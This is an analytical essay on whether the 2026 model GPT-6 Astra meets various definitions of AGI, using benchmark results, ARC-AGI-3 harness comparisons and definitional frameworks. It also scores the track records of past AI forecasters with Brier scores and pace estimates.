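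The standard Brockman described in the spring is still worth applying, because OpenAI has published scores that bear on it. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks called Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step workflows. If we treat the OSWorld score as a success rate and assume that failures are independent, the chance of completing five such tasks in a row is

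0.726^5 ≈ 20%

An assistant who is given five tasks each morning and completes all of them only one day in five does not have a high floor. But benchmark designers pick difficult tasks, and a typical office worker might fail many of them too. We can't tell from the scores whether Astra meets Brockman's standard until testers give the same tasks to ordinary people.

Brockman also told Stratechery that the form of an AI's memory is a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he is impressed by how much models can do by writing notes to themselves. OpenAI could show that Astra meets this standard by reporting how much it improves over several weeks in the same job.

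### The academic case that current systems qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature* seven months before Astra. They answer yes and say that the evidence is clear. They work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. Johnson sets out their reasoning in an account for the university.

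They define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. They then remove four requirements that people often add:

- It need not be perfect, since human experts also have gaps and make mistakes.
- It need not be universal, since no individual can do every cognitive task.
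- It need not work the way a human mind does.
- It need not surpass people, which would be superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues don't propose a single decisive test. They look for increasingly demanding evidence, as they think we do when we judge other people. At the lowest of three levels, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy. At the middle level it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical and creative matters. At the top it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people do. They judge that the leading language models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels. Their conclusion is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (An LLM is a large language model.)

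The comment answers the usual objections mostly by comparing language models with people. It likens the facts that models invent to people's false memories and cognitive biases. To the objection that models have no body, it replies that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. It also rejects standards such as perfect reliability or instant learning, which companies may want from a product but which we don't require of a person. Since the comment appeared, it has become harder to argue, as some critics do, that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail at truly new problems, because Astra did very well in games that its developers could not have shown it in advance.

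Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues beg the question. It argues that one must make clear what it would mean for a machine to have genuine intelligence before establishing that one does. The objection matters if "intelligence" means something beyond performance, such as real understanding, but it doesn't affect Legg's forecast, which is about what an agent can do.

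*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a more relevant objection, that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which should be kept separate. Someone with severe amnesia may reason well, speak fluently and know a great deal. Most of us would call them generally intelligent, even though they couldn't learn a new job, which people typically can. Similarly, Chen and colleagues could be right that a language model has general intelligence even if it isn't a minimal AGI.

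Judging machines as we judge people also has a weakness, because a machine's abilities are less closely correlated than a person's. An olympiad medal is therefore much weaker evidence that a machine can manage the ordinary tasks that minimal AGI requires.

### Which tests Astra has actually taken

The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, responded to Huang and Brockman on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests researchers have proposed over several decades. The society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or the amount of evidence required. It also conceded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

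Some of the evidence comes from tests of Astra itself. The non-profit ARC Prize tested it on the game-based benchmark ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported most of the other results, including the three office and computer scores above, as well as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The AGI Society also lists a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

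The AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for other tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to originate something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. For the imitation game, Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Such results are suggestive, since a later model is usually more capable. But a developer can change a model's behaviour between versions, and a model trained to be open about being an AI might do worse at the imitation game than its predecessor. Someone who claims that Astra is an AGI should run the tests on Astra.

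Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra then helped to formalise and verify it, but mathematicians had yet to check it independently. The AGI Society rightly points out that a task several AI systems can do together may be beyond any one of them.

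The AGI Society found other proposed dimensions of general intelligence on which nobody had directly tested Astra. Some of the older proposals in its survey are very different from benchmarks. In the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which a model without a robot can't attempt. Nils Nilsson's employment test is whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam resemble that work, but a score on it is no substitute for employing the system for a month. Of the two tests, only the employment test matters much for minimal AGI, which doesn't require a body.

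### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The AI has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The games rely only on the basic ideas that Chollet allowed in his original puzzles, so general knowledge gives little help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same non-public set of games.

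The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them. Business Standard overstates the handicap when it says the standard test strips out the memory after every move, since the notes remain.

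ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings that control how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score varies little with the effort setting when its reasoning is preserved, but depends heavily on effort when it isn't, presumably because the model has to reconstruct from its notes what it had already worked out. The reconstruction also wastes time and tokens (units of text). On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it ran about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning.

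The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For judging whether AGI has already arrived, though, there is a better case for using the higher score. People keep their train of thought between moves, and ARC Prize didn't make its human testers forget everything except their notes, so nobody knows how well they would have done under that restriction. Together, the two scores suggest that Astra learns new rules very well but is much worse at recording what it has learned, which could be a serious weakness in work that lasts longer than one game.

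The comparison with people is unusually good. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and counted the actions they needed. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The median covers only players who completed the level, so it is a slightly higher standard than a typical player's performance. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Since Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, this is strong evidence of progress on a measure where earlier models did badly.

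ARC Prize nevertheless says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. At work, a customer may change her mind, two managers may want different things, and it can be unclear for months whether a decision was good. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a small part of that range. A low score would have shown that Astra was not an AGI by this definition, but its high score doesn't show that it is one, because the skills outside the games remain untested.

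### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The two agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

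Seven of the tasks call for understanding or skilled work:

- follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

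The other three are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The list includes four of the five tasks that Marcus offered Musk in 2022 and omits the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The tasks are more varied than most benchmarks, and success at many of them would be obvious to an outsider. They also demand reliability, which Marcus has always wanted. But the threshold is higher than it looks, because a system that did all seven of the skilled tasks perfectly would still have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a great discovery to reach eight. Few people have done any of those. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It adds that Marcus had helped write the "well-educated adult" definition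 and then turned to a harder test.

Forrester's complaint is fair if the question is whether an AI has reached minimal AGI. A system that fails the bet's test might well pass Legg's. Passing the bet's test wouldn't guarantee passing Legg's either, because none of the ten tasks checks whether an AI can learn a job over several weeks. The bet better suits Legg's category of full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements.

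Astra's published results relate to only a few of the tasks. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could learn many simple video games quickly. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to formalising mathematics, but the bet requires formalising arbitrary proofs from the literature, and one example isn't enough to show that Astra can do this.

### A procedure for examining an arrival claim

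In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published a procedure called DAF-AGI for deciding whether a definition is clear enough to settle such disputes. An assessor first rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Testability: could competent judges apply the definition and agree on the result?
2. Generality: does it fix a broad range of domains in advance, or require success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for?
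3. Autonomy: does it state whether the AI must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
4. Comparison: does it specify the people or the standard that the AI must match?
5. Stability: will the same rule give comparable results over time?

The assessor then separately audits the people behind the definition, recording who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't turn the audit into a score, because a company with an interest in the outcome can still write a good definition. The five criteria aren't added into a total either, because a total would hide the reasons for a low rating.

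| Kind of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Well-educated adult | high | high | partial | high | partial |
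| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones used this procedure and found that only the first definition in the table, a performance definition, could support the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Even that definition supports the claim only if the judges accept the claimant's choice of tasks as broad enough. The claim is a reconstruction of a common argument, not a quotation. The phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a definition that requires the AI to match such a person across the whole range of abilities, but the claim is based only on the tasks on which the AI does well.

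A defender might answer that the stricter definitions are too demanding, because an AI that can already do most of what an educated adult gets paid for shouldn't fail because it has an unusual kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing a different definition, and asks only that the defender make it openly. Chen and colleagues come close to doing so, since they state which requirements they reject and why, and say that autonomy isn't part of intelligence. Huang's September post contains nothing an assessor could rate.

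DAF-AGI is a useful list of questions, but its results are weak evidence because they are one person's ratings, which no independent raters have tried to reproduce. Aguilera Briones checked the main finding by sorting the definitions in another way, but concedes that this isn't an independent trial. The evidence about AI, from 2024 and 2025, is also out of date. The strong claim failed partly because of AI's poor record on ARC puzzles, and Astra's result on the newer games greatly weakens that reason. It also failed because GPT-5 lacked long-term memory, which a claimant could answer by publishing Astra's scores for the same ten abilities.

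### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Some researchers think the whole dispute is a distraction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic or social effects, because new technology changes an economy only as firms and institutions learn to use it, which takes years or decades. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate military consequences. If a company announced AGI, everyone else might not know whether the claim was true or what to do about it.

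The events of September 2026 fit this description well. Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, other people disputed it, and the announcements gave employers and governments no new reason to act. The end of the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft removed one of the few consequences of declaring AGI. Aguilera Briones describes a related view, that people can't agree on a definition because they value different abilities and want different futures, and that more test results therefore won't end the argument.

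However, a capability can have consequences before firms adopt it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the most powerful functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI took these precautions without waiting to see Astra's effect on the economy. The example suggests that thresholds can matter, but it also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because this threshold was specific to hacking and OpenAI could apply it without deciding whether Astra was an AGI.

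Refusing to define AGI also causes a problem when a law, contract or bet mentions it. Someone will eventually have to decide whether AGI exists, and a person who rejects every threshold can't help them. Judging Legg's forecast requires a threshold too. He doesn't expect minimal AGI to transform the economy at once, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about its effects and his forecast could still come true or fail. Minimal AGI is a workable milestone for scoring a forecast, but narrower measures are better for deciding when to restrict a model or retrain a workforce.

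### A checklist applied to Astra

| Question | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Which single system is the claim about? | Astra; the Navier–Stokes proof came from another model |
| What definition did the claimants give? | none with the September claims; in the spring Brockman had described an AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer |
| Who ran the tests? | ARC Prize for ARC-AGI-3; OpenAI reported most of the other results |
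| How did ordinary people do on the same tasks? | Astra needed fewer actions than they did in the ARC games; the office and computer scores still need a comparison |
| Has a team searched for ordinary tasks that it fails, as Legg proposes? | neither Huang nor Brockman cited such a search |
| Has it learned a job over several weeks as well as a person would? | none of the results above tests this |

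The last two rows matter most for minimal AGI. A team could fill in both within Legg's proposed month or two by giving Astra ordinary work with all its tools switched on, correcting its mistakes and looking for tasks it can't learn. Finding none would support the claim that AGI has arrived much more strongly than any benchmark score has. Until then, the evidence supports calling Astra exceptionally capable but doesn't show whether it can do everything people typically can.

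Legg's forecasts imply that he did not think minimal AGI had already arrived. If he had, he would have put the chance of reaching it by 2028 close to 100%. Almost two weeks after Astra's release, CNA reported that he was still comfortable with 50%, and in November he went no higher than 65%.

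## Checking the records of past forecasters

Nobody can score Legg's 65% forecast until minimal AGI arrives or 2028 begins. Until then, the closest evidence is how other forecasts about AI turned out. A few gave dates for human-level AI that have already passed, but many more are recent and concern what AI would do within a year or two. The early forecasters mostly expected too much progress, while forecasters since 2022 have more often expected too little, at least on the tests that surveys ask about.

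### Early dates for human-level AI

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would pass his imitation game about 30% of the time. Language models now easily exceed that rate, but they reached it about 25 years late. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and no machine can do all of that work yet.

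Other early forecasters were also too hopeful. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains six forecasts from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a larger set of predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If someone had forecast only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the 95 forecasts don't all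 concern the same kind of machine.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 forecasts by supposed experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also tested the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data gave the theory little support.

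Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to perform poorly, because people learn to judge well from quick feedback, and someone who forecasts AI for 2040 gets none. They also thought that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an idea that nobody could date. This is relevant to Legg, who expects some of AI's remaining weaknesses to need new algorithms.

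The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person made the forecast. In that column, 62 forecasts were marked "expert authority", exactly the number of supposed experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of an intuition therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

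The groups look quite different when AI Impacts sorts forecasters by what they work on. Armstrong calculated the percentages in the table. The medians come from AI Impacts' cleaned dataset of 65 forecasts.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
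| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Other people | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians for futurists and other people rest on only six forecasts each. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is better supported, but it doesn't show which group is right. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that AGI researchers may know something the others don't, or that optimists may be more likely to enter the field. People who volunteer a forecast in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people in surveys. A reader who sees only forecasts in the news will therefore think researchers expect AGI sooner than they do.

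It helps to check whether a forecaster's date stays fixed, because someone who always says that AI is twenty years away can never be proved wrong. In 2009, Legg's expected date of 2028 was 19 years away, well within the popular range. He has kept roughly the same date ever since, and it is now close enough that people will soon see whether he was right. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* contrasts this sort of commitment with Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

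### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts.

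| Probability of minimal AGI before 2028 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The rule rewards honesty. If Legg really believes 65%, he can expect an average score of 0.2275 by saying so:

0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275

If he exaggerated and said 80%, he could expect 0.25, no better than someone who said 50% without thinking.

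But one score is mostly luck. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, a person who said 95% will beat Legg, even if the evidence in 2026 justified nothing like 95%. If 65% is exactly right, Legg's expected advantage over a person who says 50% is 0.25 − 0.2275 = 0.0225. The actual result will be either a gain of 0.1275 or a loss of 0.1725, both far larger than the advantage itself. The standard deviation is about 0.143, so for the expected advantage to be twice its standard error, we'd need about

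(2 × 0.143 / 0.0225)² ≈ 160

independent questions of this kind. Legg's repeated forecasts since 2011 don't help much, because they all concern roughly the same event and a single outcome will settle them together.

A likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Arrival before 2028 is 1.3 times as probable on Legg's forecast as on a forecast of 50% (0.65 / 0.50). If minimal AGI arrives by then, a reader who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should favour Legg by 57% to 43%. If it doesn't, the same reader should favour the other forecaster by 59% to 41%.

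Good forecasters can be hard to tell from mediocre ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on cinema takings, measured by root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error). The post argues that such small percentages can hide real skill, because leagues try to keep their matches unpredictable. That is a fair defence of the markets, but it also means that a forecaster needs a long record to show skill.

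### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

The Forecasting Research Institute has the best-documented recent records. In 2022 it recruited 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Its report on the first 38 questions whose answers became known, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, both gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters did worse. The percentages below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The last row scores each percentage as a yes-or-no forecast.

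| Benchmark | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average Brier score | 0.50 | 0.77 |

These scores are bad, but they amount to a single failure, because large language models improved faster than people expected and this raised the results on all three tests.

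The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a contest on world politics, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years early. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

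Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared his answers with everyone else's. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers about 18 months of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
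| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | most people 4% | 5.7% |

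An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Annualised revenue is the current rate of income scaled up to a year. Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is well above the Institute's 33%, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time, but both figures are higher than every forecast for 2026 in the table.

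Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts less so, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. If company leaders said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to eighteen. Todd says he underestimated progress too. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

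He also misread low scores. If a model goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test in six months, a straight line puts it at 10% two years after the first score. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but a straight-line forecast will be much too low before it does.

Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced its proposed Navier–Stokes solution, and the Riemann proof that Alpöge prepared with Claude followed in November 2026. Neither has official recognition yet. If we assume a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance by mid-2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance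 by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted such a result, and Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but we can't tell from one correct forecast whether he was skilful or lucky.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress, however. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their overall expectations "just right". That judgment came when AI could already write school essays but couldn't yet fold laundry. Piper, a journalist who co-wrote a review of expert forecasts, concluded that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true, since a group may be right on average about 32 milestones and wrong about the one technology that later mattered most.

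A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 also complicates Todd's claim about "almost everyone". Half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
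| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on the first two benchmarks, overestimated one and underestimated two. They got revenue wrong by almost a factor of two, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI estimates that even a correct starting figure, combined with the fastest growth rate that many of them used, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Some revenue forecasts have also been too optimistic. A news item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion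 below the company's earlier projections.

### How quickly AI 2027 came true

Scoring a forecast of a whole sequence of events as a simple hit or miss discards most of the information. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. A pace of 100% would mean that events were on schedule, and 50% that they were taking twice as long.

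In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace of the measurable predictions at about 65%. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. In October, Todd gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The individual predictions varied a great deal in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. Its annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

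The overall figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the lower figures, and grouping does prevent a topic with ten predictions from counting ten times as much as a topic with one. The result for the time horizon depends on which forecast they compare it with. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central version of their model, but 66% as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

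At 65% of the forecast pace, automated programming would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The same calculation at 75%, counting from April 2025, gives about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved their 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They based the scenario on the course of events that seemed most likely, but each thought there was more than an even chance that things would take longer. A pace of 65% or 75% is therefore consistent with their probabilities, and it shows that an unusually early scenario was closer to what happened in 2025 than many forecasters would have guessed.

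### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". He added that twelve months on, it "may" be writing practically all of it. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the "may" and stated that AI would be writing all code within a year.

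The six months ended in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows how much the verdict depends on which code is counted. Its figures are estimates based partly on private conversations.

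| Which code counts | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Was Amodei right? |
|---|---|---|
| All professional programming | well short of Anthropic's share | no |
| Lines that Anthropic added to its shared code | about 50% | no |
| The same, for a minority of Anthropic's teams | about 90% | yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts for a single use | probably nearer 90% than 50% | perhaps |

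Amodei's original words don't mention Anthropic, so the top row, which is the worst for him, is the most natural reading. Redwood Research chose the second row as a charitable compromise and expected the share to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast. That would make Amodei only three to nine months late, but if his best guess was four and a half months, the change would have taken two to three times as long as he expected. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) was more lenient. It called his remarks "too facile" but allowed that he might be right if one simply counts lines.

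Redwood Research also tried to score him as if he had given a probability, and suggested 65% for success within six months. A miss then gives him a Brier score of 0.4225, the same as Legg will get if 2028 begins without minimal AGI. A sceptic who had said 25% would score 0.0625. Redwood Research's own unit was the bit. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving twice the probability to what actually happens. The sceptic gave 75% to a miss and Amodei 35%, so the sceptic's gain is

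log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

This is roughly what someone gets for calling one coin toss correctly with complete confidence. The miss counts only slightly against Amodei on this score. His later claim that the forecast had come true is a better reason for caution, because anyone who relies on company leaders both for forecasts and for reports of whether they came true could be misled twice.

Even a correct figure for AI's share of lines of code might be a poor measure of its effect on productivity. AI makes code easier to produce, so programmers produce more code of low value. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger describes an October 2026 study in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

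Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists raises the same problem. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his career advice, but finding out whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021 would require testing it on scans.

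### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Predictions of next year's benchmark scores would help us choose between AGI forecasts if people who expect AGI at different times also predicted different scores, and one group was more accurate. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did forecast higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than people who expected them later. But the two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those who expected the machines later could easily be due to chance.

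Two people can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of about 2031. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. If both made the same forecast for FrontierMath and it proved correct, as could happen, we'd have learned nothing about whose AGI forecast to believe.

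Superforecasters have a good record, but on other subjects. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Most AGI forecasts cover much longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* cautions that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over periods this long. Their low scores on the AI benchmark questions are a reason to suspect that 1% was too low, but don't show by how much. The superforecasters also made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

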